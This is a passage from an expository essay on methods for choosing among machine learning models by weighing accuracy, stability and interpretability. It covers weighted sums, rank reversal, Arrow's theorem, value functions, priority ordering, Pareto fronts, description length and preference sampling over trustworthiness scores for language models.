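SIRUS ranks first under equal weights, but it loses the lead to NodeHarvest when the accuracy weight rises from a third to about 0.36. At a half, SIRUS is last. NodeHarvest leads up to 0.6, and RuleFit, which is last under equal weights, leads beyond that. The Covering Algorithm comes first with half the weight on simplicity and a quarter on each of the others, and the regression tree narrowly comes first with 0.55 on accuracy, 0.20 on stability and 0.25 on simplicity. So the measurements alone don't rule out any of the five.

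In 2004 Freitas called such weights "magic numbers" and complained that papers tend to justify them with vague claims that they were determined empirically. He repeated the complaint in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications* (2024), where he asks how a user could justify weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for accuracy and model size over 0.67 and 0.33.

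Philosophers of science have described the same problem in the choice between theories. Thomas Kuhn argued that two scientists can agree that accuracy and simplicity both matter, weight them differently, and so prefer different theories without either being irrational. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that Kuhn thought there were many acceptable formulas for combining such criteria, rather than none, and nothing to single out the right one.

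Varying the weights shows whether the winner depends on them. Sometimes the ranking barely changes. *FinTrace* (2026) ranks 13 language models on financial tasks by the average of nine measures. Taking the median instead gave a rank correlation of 0.974 with the published order, meaning that a single pair swapped places, and the top five stayed the same. *BenchScope* (2026) found a less stable result in a ranking of more than 4,500 language models on six benchmarks. Under moderate random changes to the weights, the leader changed 19% of the time. The leader under equal weights ranked 441st on the mathematics benchmark.

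Margot and Luta's results hardly changed under a second set of weights, but this is less reassuring than it sounds. The second set gave less weight to scores that varied more, and they observe that accuracy varied over a wider range than stability or simplicity, so it probably reduced the weight on accuracy. On Machine, SIRUS is vulnerable to an increase in that weight.

Weights are easier to argue about when they are in natural units. *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) builds the trade-off into the learning algorithm, which looks for the tree that minimises

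loss + λ × number of leaves

A leaf is an endpoint of the tree. If the loss is the error rate and the penalty per leaf, λ, is 0.01, an extra leaf must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. A doctor or a loan officer can judge whether that is too strict, but hardly anyone could say what is wrong with a weight of 0.75. This doesn't determine the right λ, but it gives people a specific trade-off to debate.

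### A weighted sum can never pick some good candidates

A weighted sum can miss the model a user would like best, even if the user tries every possible weight. Freitas gives the example of an employer who wants someone who knows both machine learning and statistics. Three applicants score (9.5, 5), (7, 7) and (5, 9.5) on the two subjects.

If the weights add up to 1, the middle applicant's total is always 7. The other two applicants average 7.25 on each subject, so their totals also average 7.25 whatever the weights, and at least one of them is above 7. The middle applicant therefore never wins, even though many employers might prefer the only person who knows both subjects well. If these scores were for accuracy and interpretability, the model that is fairly good at both would never win.

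*MONISE* (Raimundo and Von Zuben, 2017) proves the general result that a weighted sum with positive weights never selects a candidate dominated by a mixture of other candidates. Here the mixture is half of each outer applicant, which gives (7.25, 7.25). The employer can't hire this mixture, and a mixture of models is not much use either. Tossing a coin for each case to decide which of two models makes the prediction would give the average of their accuracies, but anyone who wanted to understand the predictions would have to learn both models.

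On a graph with one quality on each axis, such candidates sit in a dent in the Pareto front. Mathematicians call a front with dents non-convex, and *ParetoChat* (2026) uses the standard term "unsupported" for the points that no weighted sum can reach. If the front bulges outwards everywhere, a weighted sum can reach any point on it with the right weights. Learned models are unlikely to form such a front, because rules and nodes come in whole numbers and an analyst usually has only a few models to compare.

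Whether the front has a dent can depend on how one measures simplicity. The three trees on the front in the earlier table have accuracies of 88%, 92% and 95%, with 5, 12 and 300 nodes. If each node adds the same penalty, as in the penalty on leaves, the 12-node tree gets the highest combined score for a wide range of weights. Margot and Luta instead divide the smallest size by the tree's own size, which gives simplicity scores of 1, 0.417 and 0.017. A mixture of the smallest and largest trees with an average accuracy of 92% then has a simplicity of 0.438. This is higher than 0.417, so no weights can give the 12-node tree the highest combined score. Yet many people would probably choose that tree, since it is four points more accurate than the smallest tree and has only seven more nodes.

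Freitas notes that a product picks the balanced applicant, since 7 × 7 is 49 and 9.5 × 5 is 47.5. But if the two qualities are weighted by exponents that sum to 1, the balanced applicant wins only when both exponents are between about 0.476 and 0.524. An applicant with (6.8, 6.8) would still be on the Pareto front but would not win with any exponents. Chiu (2025) ran into the same limit in *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects*. He used a product to choose short sets of rules that describe who benefits from a treatment, trading the size of the group against the size of the benefit, and he acknowledges that his formula "still cannot reach some solutions".

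The Chebyshev form, another formula, can reach every point on the front. It measures how far each model falls short of an ideal score on each quality, multiplies those shortfalls by the weights, and picks the model whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With an ideal of (9.5, 9.5) and equal weights, each outer applicant has a largest shortfall of 4.5 and the balanced one has 2.5, so the balanced one wins. It also wins at any other weight between about 0.36 and 0.64. Chiu avoided this form because it makes the search harder. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020), which used it to train neural networks, found it no more burdensome than a weighted sum. The difficulty hardly matters when choosing among a handful of finished models. The drawback is that the form counts only the largest shortfall, so at equal weights a model with shortfalls of 2.5 and 2.5 ties with one that has 2.5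 and 0.

Missing a balanced model does no harm to a user who would trade accuracy for interpretability at the same rate everywhere, because one of the extreme models is better for them whatever that rate is. The sum fails users whose rate changes, who would give up a lot of accuracy to make an unreadable model readable but very little to make a readable one shorter. I expect most users are like that, but Freitas adds that they may not know it in advance. In his example, the employer would have thought of multiplying the scores only after meeting the applicant they liked.

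### A poor model can change which good model wins

Margot and Luta score simplicity relative to the shortest model, so adding a new candidate can change how the existing ones rank. For example, with equal weights on the three qualities, adding a very short and nearly useless model C could reverse the order of models A and B.

| Model | Accuracy | Stability | Total rule length | Index without C | Index with C |
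|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2 | – | 0.47 |

Without C, B is the shortest model and scores 1 for simplicity, while A scores 0.5. Adding C, which nobody would use, lowers B's simplicity score to 0.2 and A's to 0.1. B's lead in simplicity shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, while A's lead in accuracy stays at 0.3, so A now wins even though neither model has changed.

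Decision analysts call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) defines it as a change in the ranking after a modification that should not affect it, such as adding an option or a near duplicate. Critics say it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that a preference between two options should not depend on a third.

In Margot and Luta's formula, only the shortest model sets the scale, so adding a dominated model can't cause a reversal. Min-max rescaling, which gives the best candidate 1 and the worst 0, lacks this protection. Suppose model A has 20 rules and an accuracy of 0.9, while model B has 10 rules and an accuracy of 0.6. A scores 0 for simplicity and B scores 1, so if the index adds accuracy and simplicity, B leads by 1.6 to 0.9. Adding a model with 110 rules and worse accuracy than either raises A's simplicity score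 to 0.9, and A then leads by 1.8 to 1.6. *TOPSIS-RAD* (2026) demonstrates a similar reversal in another ranking method, caused by an option that every other option dominates. Min-max rescaling is still in use, and *TML-Bench* (2026) applies it to build a leaderboard of AI systems that do data science.

One could avoid scales by comparing models two at a time and counting the qualities on which each is better. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) considers this rule for leaderboards, counting tasks instead of qualities, and notes that adding or removing other models can't affect the result for any pair. But the pairwise results can form a cycle. On the Machine data, SIRUS beats NodeHarvest on stability and simplicity, NodeHarvest beats the Covering Algorithm on accuracy and stability, and the Covering Algorithm beats SIRUS on accuracy and simplicity. None of the five algorithms beats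 all the others. With only two qualities, the rule can't decide between any two models on the front, because each is better on one quality.

Okasha connects this kind of failure to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 about combining voters' rankings. Treat each quality as a voter that ranks the models. With at least three models, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

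- it gives a ranking whatever the individual rankings are;
- it puts one model above another if every quality does;
- its order for any two models depends only on how the qualities rank those two;
- it does not simply follow one quality in every case.

The theorem applies when a rule uses only the order of the models on each quality. Following Amartya Sen, Okasha finds it most promising to use more information, such as how large the differences are and how a difference in one quality compares with a difference in another. Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, proposes giving qualitative grades on each criterion and combining them by Majority Judgment, a voting method based on median grades. A grade of "good" for simplicity need not change when another model is added, but someone still has to decide that "good" simplicity and "good" accuracy are on a par.

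A practical remedy for an index is to fix the ends of each scale before looking at the candidates. *TOPSIS-RAD* does this with limits that the decision-maker sets, so adding or removing options can't reverse the order of those that remain. But the choice of scale can still change the winner. If simplicity is 1 − L/100, where L is the rule length, A beats B with or without C. A also wins if simplicity is 2/L, but B wins if it is 10/L, capped at 1.

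Freitas questioned this kind of normalisation in 2004, using Cherkauer and Shavlik's score as an example. The score divides the size of a tree by the number of training examples. Freitas asks why it shouldn't divide by the size of the largest tree found so far, which also gives a number between 0 and 1. With 1,000 examples and a largest tree of 450 nodes, a point of accuracy would then offset 27 nodes instead of 60. He calls normalisation a source of inductive bias, meaning it favours some models for reasons other than their fit to the data, and no mathematical argument shows that one version is always best.

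### A product depends on where zero lies

Multiplying the scores avoids one of these problems. Measuring accuracy from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 multiplies every model's product by 100, so the ranking stays the same. In a sum, the same change would make accuracy dominate interpretability unless the weights were adjusted too. However, a product's ranking can change if either score's zero point moves.

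When an index multiplies accuracy by interpretability, the ranking can depend on where the accuracy scale starts. Suppose one model has an accuracy of 0.90 and an interpretability of 0.40, and another has 0.70 and 0.55. The products are 0.360 and 0.385, so the second model ranks higher. But if the task is to choose between two equally common classes, guessing gets half the cases right, and it seems fair to count only the accuracy above 0.5. The products are then 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 and 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11, so the first model ranks higher. If the index added the two scores instead, subtracting 0.5 from both accuracies would lower both totals equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

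The product's preference for balanced candidates also depends on where zero is on the scale. A product behaves more like a sum as the scores move further from zero. In Freitas's hiring example, adding 10 to every score puts an unbalanced applicant ahead of the balanced one, with 19.5 × 15 = 292.5 against 17 × 17 = 289.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which scores countries from 0 to 100, deliberately uses this. One of its robustness checks replaces the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which is a root of a product. It adds 50 to each score first and subtracts 50 from the result, to cope with zeros and to soften the penalty for uneven scores. For a country with 0 on one component and 100 on another, equally weighted, the ordinary average is 50 and the plain geometric mean is 0. With the shift, the result is about 37, so the choice of 50 is in effect another, less visible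 weight.

Some quantities do have a natural zero. Freitas gives the example of a company that multiplies the probability that a customer will leave by the revenue the customer brings in. Zero means the same thing to everyone on both scales, and the product is the revenue the company can expect to lose. Accuracy also has a reasonable zero, the performance of a naive baseline, which is where Margot and Luta start their scale. On Lahav and colleagues' heart-failure records, where the baseline is 81.2%, a model with 85% accuracy would be less than four points above zero rather than 85.

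Zero interpretability is much harder to define. If the score is 1 divided by the number of rules, no model reaches zero. If it is 1 minus the ratio of the model's rule count to the largest rule count in the comparison, the model with the most rules gets zero, and multiplying that by its accuracy gives zero however accurate it is. Chiu notes the same effect in his own formula, where a group with no measured benefit scores zero whatever its size.

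### Whether it makes sense to add them at all

Freitas's most basic objection is that accuracy and comprehensibility are different kinds of thing, so their sum is meaningless and the meaning of their product is questionable. This objection would remain even if everyone agreed on weights and scales. For example, if a customer earns $50,000 and has five children, adding the two numbers gives 50,005, which means nothing. Rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because income and children are still different kinds of thing. Dividing income by the number of dependants gives a meaningful quantity, but multiplying income by age doesn't seem to. Freitas finds the problem particularly awkward in data mining, where the results are supposed to be understandable.

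The best reply comes from multi-attribute value theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook. On this view one adds the *value* of a level of accuracy to the *value* of a level of interpretability, and both values come from a particular person's preferences:

V = v₁(accuracy) + v₂(interpretability)

The person prefers one model to another exactly when the first has the higher V. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, explain how to construct the two functions by using a step on one quality as the unit for measuring the other.

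Suppose a user is choosing among decision trees, and the starting point is a tree with 80% accuracy and 100 nodes. The analyst takes the step from 80% to 82% as the unit, and asks how small an 80% tree would have to be to be exactly as good as an 82% tree with 100 nodes. The user says 60 nodes, so going from 100 nodes to 60 is also worth one unit. The analyst next asks how small an 80% tree would have to be to match an 82% tree with 60 nodes, and so on. Measuring accuracy with the step from 100 nodes to 60 works in the same way. The invented answers might give this:

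| Value | Accuracy | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100 |
| 1 | 82% | 60 |
| 2 | 85% | 35 |
| 3 | 89% | 20 |

A tree with 85% accuracy and 35 nodes scores 2 + 2 = 4. A tree with 89% accuracy and 100 nodes scores 3, as does one with 80% accuracy and 20 nodes, so the balanced tree has the highest total. The totals also have a meaning, which partly answers Freitas. A total of 3 means that a tree is as good to this user as one with 89% accuracy and 100 nodes.

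Dropping the raw scores removes several of the earlier difficulties. Adding another tree to the comparison doesn't change the values, because they are attached to levels of accuracy and size, not to ranks among the candidates. The choice between a sum and a product also stops mattering, because, as Bouyssou and Pirlot point out, taking the exponential of V turns the sum into a product with the same ranking. The two forms differ only when someone applies them to scales that did not come from preferences.

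Not everyone's preferences fit such a sum. With two qualities, the theory asks for the following:

- The user can compare any two models, and does so consistently. If they prefer the first to the second and the second to the third, they prefer the first to the third.
- Preferences on one quality don't depend on the level of the other, which is called independence. If a smaller tree is better at 90% accuracy, it must also be better at 60%.
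- The measured steps fit together, which is called the Thomsen condition. In the example, the user must find a tree with 85% and 60 nodes exactly as good as one with 82% and 35 nodes, since both are worth 3. None of the earlier answers guarantees this, so the analyst has to ask.
- Any difference on one quality is finite in terms of the other, so that enough equal steps will eventually cover it. Someone who would not give up any accuracy for any amount of simplicity fails this condition.
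- Both qualities matter, and there are enough levels in between to find exact matches.

Independence is the condition most likely to fail here. Bouyssou and Pirlot illustrate such a failure with a diner who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish. For learned models, Margot and Luta remark that the other scores may not be worth looking at when accuracy is too low, which implies that independence fails. If a tree does no better than guessing, few people care whether it has 10 nodes or 100. The natural fix is to set a minimum accuracy and use the index only above it.

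A third quality makes independence more demanding. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) explains that the trade-off between any qualities must then stay the same whatever the level of the others. If the qualities are accuracy, stability and simplicity, a user must be willing to give up the same amount of accuracy for a shorter list of rules whether or not the rules change with every new sample. That seems doubtful, since a short list is much less useful if next month's data will produce a different one. With at least three qualities, the Thomsen condition is no longer a separate requirement.

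Exact matches are also a problem, because a tree can have 12 nodes or 13 but nothing in between. Gonzales notes that the standard theories rule out such discrete variables. For a finite list of models, the analyst can instead ask the user to compare some pairs, write each answer as an inequality between unknown values, and have a computer check whether any values satisfy them all. Independence alone does not guarantee an additive representation for a finite list. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine options that satisfies independence but has no such representation.

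In this theory, a weight also makes sense only for a stated range on each quality. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to set weights by asking which quality is "more important". Accuracy may be far more important than size in general, but if the candidates range from 94% to 95% accuracy and from 10 to 1,000 nodes, the difference in size could easily matter more. Margot and Luta's equal weights, and those of Krishnan and Hougen, were not set by comparing differences over such ranges.

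Even when all the conditions hold, V measures how one user would trade accuracy against interpretability, not how trustworthy a model is. A user with consistent preferences may still rely on the wrong model, for instance because a tree's node count is a poor guide to whether they could spot a mistake in it.

The questions are also hard to answer. Bouyssou and Pirlot say that analysts seldom use the full procedure in practice. People must judge when two imaginary options are exactly equal, an error in an early answer carries over into later ones, and cognitive biases can affect the answers. With only a few models, it may be easier to compare real pairs directly and ask what gain on one quality would make up for a loss on another, without writing down a formula. Building a value function is easier to justify when there are thousands of candidates or when new ones keep arriving.

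## Ways to choose without fixed weights

Users who can't justify an exact weight can often say which quality matters more to them. They can then use priority ordering, also called the lexicographic approach, which compares models on the most important quality and moves to the next one only if they tie. Since two accuracies are almost never exactly equal, the user also sets a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as a tie.

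### Priority ordering

Kaufman and Michalski (1999), in *Learning From Inconsistent and Noisy Data*, built a way to choose without fixed weights into the rule learner AQ18. The user lists the criteria in order and gives each a tolerance. AQ18 finds the best candidate on the first criterion, drops every candidate that falls short of it by more than the tolerance, and repeats this with the next criterion on the remaining candidates. If several are left at the end, it picks the one that did best on the first criterion.

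AQ18 still used weights, because its main criterion was a weighted product of how many positive cases a rule covers and how much better than chance it is. In a test on medical records, when coverage had a low weight, the broadest rule for arthritis had four conditions and covered 271 of the 1,171 arthritis patients. When coverage had a high weight, the broadest rule had a single condition, about education, and covered 940.

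In 2024 Freitas described a version that compares two models at a time. His example puts accuracy first and fairness second, with a tolerance of 0.01. A classifier with accuracy 0.69 and fairness 0.85 beats one with 0.70 and 0.80, because their accuracies are within the tolerance and the first is fairer. A third classifier, with accuracy 0.90 and fairness 0.60, beats both on accuracy alone.

Freitas concedes that the tolerance works somewhat like a weight, since a quality with a small tolerance decides more comparisons. He thinks this does little harm in practice, because people set tolerances of about 1% to 5% of a quality's range and the order of the qualities mostly determines the choice. That is fair when the candidates are far apart, but when their accuracies are close, which is when the choice is hard, the tolerance can decide the outcome by itself. For example, the earlier table includes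 a tree with 95% accuracy and 300 nodes and another with 92% accuracy and 12 nodes. The method picks the first tree with a tolerance of two percentage points and the second with a tolerance of three.

One could base the tolerance on a statistical test, so that only differences too large to be luck count. With 300 test cases, a tolerance of 0.01 is three cases, a difference that could be luck. But Freitas pointed out in 2004 that someone must still choose a confidence level, and 95% and 99% are equally defensible.

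Under priority ordering, the size of the improvement in the second quality also makes no difference. With a tolerance of one point, a tree with 94.1% accuracy and 299 nodes beats one with 95% and 300, which gives up nine correct predictions in a thousand to save one node. But a five-node tree with 93.9% accuracy would lose to the 300-node tree. Very few people have such preferences. The tolerance partly addresses the problem by letting the second quality decide when the difference in the first is small. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) justifies it with the example of a house buyer who cares most about price but wouldn't turn down a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

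### Tolerances and cycles

Suppose a rule picks the more accurate of two models, unless their accuracies differ by 0.01 or less, in which case it picks the more interpretable one. Three models have accuracies of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and each is more interpretable than the one before. The second then beats the first and the third beats the second, both on interpretability. But the first beats the third, because their accuracies differ by 0.02. A search that compares models in pairs and keeps the winner can therefore end with any of the three, depending on the order of the comparisons.

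Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, used this pattern to test whether people make circular choices, preferring A to B and B to C, but C to A. In his example, an employer hires the applicant with the higher IQ unless the gap is three points or less, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. He offered students gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Six of the eight students in the main experiment made circular choices. They tended to choose the bigger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and the better odds when the gambles were far apart. Tversky had picked those eight from 18 because a first session suggested they might behave this way, so the result doesn't show how common the pattern is.

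*Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reexamines his data and more than 20 other studies, and argues that there is still no unambiguous evidence of such cycles. That dispute is about whether people's preferences form cycles, and it doesn't affect the arithmetic above, which shows that the rule can produce them.

Other pairwise rules can also produce cycles on real scores. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared pairs of language models by a vote among three metrics, with near-ties as abstentions, and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test. A subject counted if any three of the six metrics produced a cycle, so this result is a poor guide to how often priority ordering would produce one.

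AQ18's original procedure avoids the problem because it compares every candidate with the best one left instead of comparing candidates in pairs. Manzini and Mariotti show that the same kind of step-by-step elimination can give a definite choice where pairwise preferences are cyclic. In the example, only the models with 0.80 and 0.79 survive the first step, and the procedure then chooses the 0.79 model because it is more interpretable. The table shows both versions applied to the trees with 88%, 92% and 95% accuracy and 5, 12 and 300 nodes, respectively.

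| Tolerance on accuracy | Comparing in pairs | Comparing with the best |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 points | 300 nodes | 300 nodes |
| 3 to under 4 points | 12 nodes | 12 nodes |
| 4 to under 7 points | cycle | 12 nodes |
| 7 points or more | 5 nodes | 5 nodes |

Tolerances of four and five points are within the range Freitas calls usual, so the cycle doesn't need a strange setting.

A drawback of comparing models with the best one is that removing a model that would not have been chosen can change the choice. If the model with 0.80 accuracy is removed, the choice moves from the model with 0.79 to the one with 0.78. This is a form of the rank reversal that relative simplicity scores produce.

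Priority ordering has done reasonably well in guiding a search. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, used it to find changes that would reverse a prediction, such as a change in salary that would lead a bank's model to approve a rejected loan. Across 15 combinations of model type and dataset, it clearly beat a search based on Pareto dominance on the top-priority objective, which was whether the change really reverses the prediction. The two were about equal on the other three objectives. Only two of the four objectives had a natural order, so Doyle-Finch and Freitas had to try two different orderings.

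### Returning the whole Pareto front

The Pareto approach discards every model that another one dominates and gives the user all the rest, without requiring an order of priority among the criteria or a tolerance. The user then chooses from the remaining models. Freitas argues that this leads to a much better informed decision than choosing weights before the search.

The user, or an analyst, still decides at the start which qualities to measure and how. The search itself also involves choices. For example, NSGA-II, probably the most popular Pareto-based algorithm, is designed to spread its candidates along the front, so someone has to define a distance between them.

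Because the approach does not prioritize one objective over another, it keeps models that no one would want. *Fair Feature Selection* (2023) gives the example of a classifier with the smallest size and very low accuracy, which can stay on the front for many rounds of a search. Priority ordering with accuracy first would reject it immediately. A rule that makes the same prediction for everyone is also usually on the front, because no model is simpler.

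The front also grows as qualities are added to the comparison. To dominate another model, a model must be at least as good on every quality, and each new quality is another chance to fail. If the scores were independent random numbers, the front for 1,000 models would contain on average about:

- 7 models with two qualities;
- 29 with three;
- 76 with four;
- 157 with five.

Steinle simulated 1,000 models with three random qualities and found that 30 were on the Pareto front. The front is larger when models that are better on one quality tend to be worse on another, as is often the case with accuracy and simplicity.

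Several methods pick one model from the front automatically. One picks the knee, the point after which further gains in accuracy require much larger losses of interpretability. Among the three trees, going from 5 nodes to 12 adds four points of accuracy, and going from 12 to 300 adds only three, so the 12-node tree is the knee. The choice of knee depends on the scale used for interpretability. On Margot and Luta's simplicity score, the same tree lies in a dent in the front and is not a knee.

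Another method takes the model closest to an ideal point that has the best score on every quality. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) used this method because it should not favour any one objective. It sensibly chose the model on validation data before measuring it on the test set. But distance also depends on how the qualities are scaled. The 12-node tree is closest if accuracy and node count are both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the three trees, but the five-node tree is closest with raw accuracy and Margot and Luta's simplicity score.

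In 2004 Freitas mentioned a third possibility, picking the model that dominates the most others. In the earlier table of five trees, the 12-node and 300-node trees each dominate one tree, so they tie. If the search had also produced a 60-node tree with 90% accuracy, the 12-node tree would win, even though the two leading trees would be the same. The choice therefore depends on how many bad trees the search happened to try.

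None of these methods uses the user's preferences, and Freitas warns that they may not choose the best model for the user. In symbolic regression, researchers pick an equation from the front by eye, by fixing a length in advance or by making up a formula. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, says these choices have no rigorous justification but may radically alter the result.

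### Minimum description length

Desmond's alternative measures accuracy and simplicity in the same unit. Suppose one person wants to send a dataset to another in as short a message as possible. They could send a model first and then whatever corrections the receiver needs to recover the data exactly. The total length is

L(D) = L(H) + L(D|H)

where D is the data, H is the model (the hypothesis), L(H) is the length of the model's description and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections. The minimum description length principle picks the model with the smallest total. A bigger model costs more to send but usually needs fewer corrections.

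Suppose the three trees, with 5, 12 and 300 nodes, make 120, 80 and 50 mistakes on 1,000 training cases with two classes. To correct a tree's predictions, the sender only has to identify the cases it gets wrong, which takes about 525, 398 and 282 bits. The 300-node tree saves 116 bits over the 12-node tree but has 288 more nodes, so it is worth sending only if each node takes less than about 0.4 bits to describe, which is implausibly little. The 12-node tree saves 127 bits over the smallest tree and has seven more nodes, so it is worth sending if each node takes up to about 18 bits. The method therefore selects the 12-node tree anywhere between about 0.4 and 18 bits per node, without anyone having to choose a weight.

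With 10,000 cases and the same error rates, the saving is about ten times as large, and the 300-node tree is chosen if each node takes less than about 4 bits to encode. More data can justify a more complicated model, because a pattern that holds in more cases is less likely to be an accident, but it doesn't make the tree easier to read. Description length mainly guards against fitting noise, and someone who wants a model they can check by hand may need a much smaller one than the one that minimizes description length.

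Desmond applies the principle in exhaustive symbolic regression, which generates every possible equation from a chosen set of operators up to a maximum size, fits each one to the data and ranks them by description length:

L(D) = −log ℒ + k log n − (p/2) log 3 + Σ log cⱼ + Σ (½ log Iᵢᵢ + log |θᵢ|)

The first term is the code length of the corrections, where ℒ is the likelihood, the probability of the data according to the fitted equation. The second is the code length of the equation's structure, which has k nodes drawn from n distinct operators. The remaining terms are the code length of its numbers, which are whole-number constants cⱼ and p fitted parameters θᵢ. The precision of each parameter depends on Iᵢᵢ, which measures how sharply the fit worsens when that parameter changes. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

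He applied it to the expansion of the universe, using 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies and, separately, 1,590 supernovae. In each case, more than 30 equations scored better than the simplest standard equation from cosmology. The top equations had five nodes, while the standard one had seven. They led it by 7.1 nats on the galaxy data and 4.9 nats on the supernovae, which makes them about 1,240 and 136 times as probable under this method.

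Over the range of the data, the winning equations behave almost identically to the standard one and rank higher because they are shorter, so Desmond does not conclude that the standard equation is wrong. A test on the motion of stars and gas in galaxies also shows that, with limited data, the shortest description need not be the true one. When he and his colleagues generated artificial data from a known equation, the method still preferred equations that behave differently from that equation at very low accelerations.

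The main objection, which Freitas had already raised in 2004, is that the totals depend entirely on how the analyst chooses to encode a model in bits. There are many possible encodings, and none is best for every problem. Freitas compares this choice to setting weights by hand. In Desmond's formula, for example, if tan is one of the available operators, tan(x) has two nodes and its structure takes 1.4 nats to encode. If only sin, cos and division are available, the same function is sin(x)/cos(x), whose structure has five nodes and takes 6.9 nats. That difference alone makes the function 256 times less probable in the ranking.

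Desmond accepts that there is a choice here. He shows that the formula is nearly equivalent to a Bayesian calculation in which short equations start with a higher probability, and that one can replace this starting assumption. He did so for inflation, the rapid expansion thought to have followed the Big Bang. The standard encoding put first an equation with four exponentials inside one another:

exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ))))

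The equation has only six nodes, but Desmond thinks it unlikely to come from any sensible physical theory. He then used an encoding that gives shorter descriptions to equations resembling those in the existing literature, and the top-ranked equations became much more ordinary, such as a constant times another constant plus the square of log φ. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement made in choosing the encoding. The six-node equation also shows that an equation with a short description can be very hard to interpret.

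### Sampling the weights

Steinle keeps the weighted sum but doesn't commit to any one set of weights. He compares his method, preference sampling, to a hiring manager who asks a panel of colleagues with different priorities to name one candidate each. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random set of weights that add up to 1.
2. Compute every model's weighted sum with those weights.
3. Give one vote to the model with the highest sum.
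4. Repeat many times, and choose the model with the most votes.

A model's trustworthiness score is its share of the votes. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which the user controls through alpha, a list of one positive number per quality. When alpha is [1, 1, 1], every combination of weights is equally likely. Steinle suggests [5, 3, 3] for a user who favours the first quality with medium confidence. Larger numbers keep the drawn weights closer to their averages.

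Steinle tested the method on two sets of published scores for language models. TrustLLM rates 21 models on six qualities, including truthfulness, safety and privacy, and DecodingTrust rates eight models on eight qualities. With every alpha set to 1, GPT-4 won on TrustLLM with 45% of the votes, and Llama 2 won on DecodingTrust with 56%. Pareto filtering always kept more than half of the models. It left 11, 12 or all 21 of the TrustLLM models, depending on how Steinle combined their sub-scores, and seven of the eight DecodingTrust models.

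Steinle considers it an advantage that preference sampling always reduced the candidates to one model. But any rule that picks the model with the most votes will do that unless there is a tie, whether or not the model is a good choice. Pareto filtering leaves several models because the scores alone don't determine which one is best.

He also reports that even with up to 100 million draws, only 5 of the 11 Pareto-optimal models on TrustLLM and 4 of the 7 on DecodingTrust ever won a vote. He concludes that Pareto optimality is a poor standard of trustworthiness, since it admits models that would hardly ever be anyone's first choice.

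This is partly a property of weighted sums, which can't pick a model that a mixture of others dominates. In Freitas's hiring example, the balanced applicant would get no votes from any number of draws, and the two specialists would get half each. Baidu's model Ernie also got no votes on TrustLLM, although it was on the Pareto front and came second to GPT-4 under plain averaging. On the scores that Steinle used for the vote, a mixture of one quarter GPT-4, one quarter Llama-3-8B and one half Llama-2-13B beats Ernie on all six qualities, so no weights could have made it win. Steinle's expectation that every model on the front would eventually win with enough draws would hold for the Chebyshev form, but it doesn't hold for a weighted sum.

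One can also apply preference sampling to Margot and Luta's scores for the Machine dataset. If every combination of weights on accuracy, stability and simplicity is equally likely, the area in which each algorithm wins gives its exact share.

| Algorithm | Index with equal weights | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| SIRUS | 0.570 | 28% |
| NodeHarvest | 0.560 | 20% |
| Covering Algorithm | 0.553 | 40% |
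| Regression tree | 0.520 | 0.2% |
| RuleFit | 0.413 | 12% |

The Covering Algorithm ranks third with equal weights, but it wins the vote easily because no other model comes close to it on simplicity. SIRUS and NodeHarvest split votes because both are very stable. Without SIRUS, NodeHarvest would win by 45% to 43%, so removing a losing candidate changes the winner. Steinle notes that GPT-3.5 may have taken votes from GPT-4 in the same way in his own results on DecodingTrust, and he suggests that voting theory could help. He also admits that the method gives no credit to a model that often comes a close second.

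The user sets alpha by judgement, and the result can be sensitive to it. On TrustLLM, raising the value for privacy from 1 to 2 and leaving the other five at 1 changed the winner from GPT-4 to Llama 2, which got 44% of the votes. With privacy at 10, Llama 2 got 99%. Values of 1 and 2 give privacy average weights of 17% and 29%, and choosing between the values is no easier than choosing between those weights. The method does add a measure of how far the choice of model depends on the weights. A 45% share for the winner is a useful warning that other models won most of the draws.

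### Combining ordering with Pareto comparison

Freitas proposed a hybrid of priority ordering and Pareto comparison in 2024 for users who can rank some qualities but not others. The user sorts the qualities into groups, then chooses which method to use within each group and which to use between groups. His main example compares two classifiers that predict whether a patient has a certain cancer, using four measures in two groups.

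| Measure | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Constraint violations | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Size | 0.30 | 0.50 |

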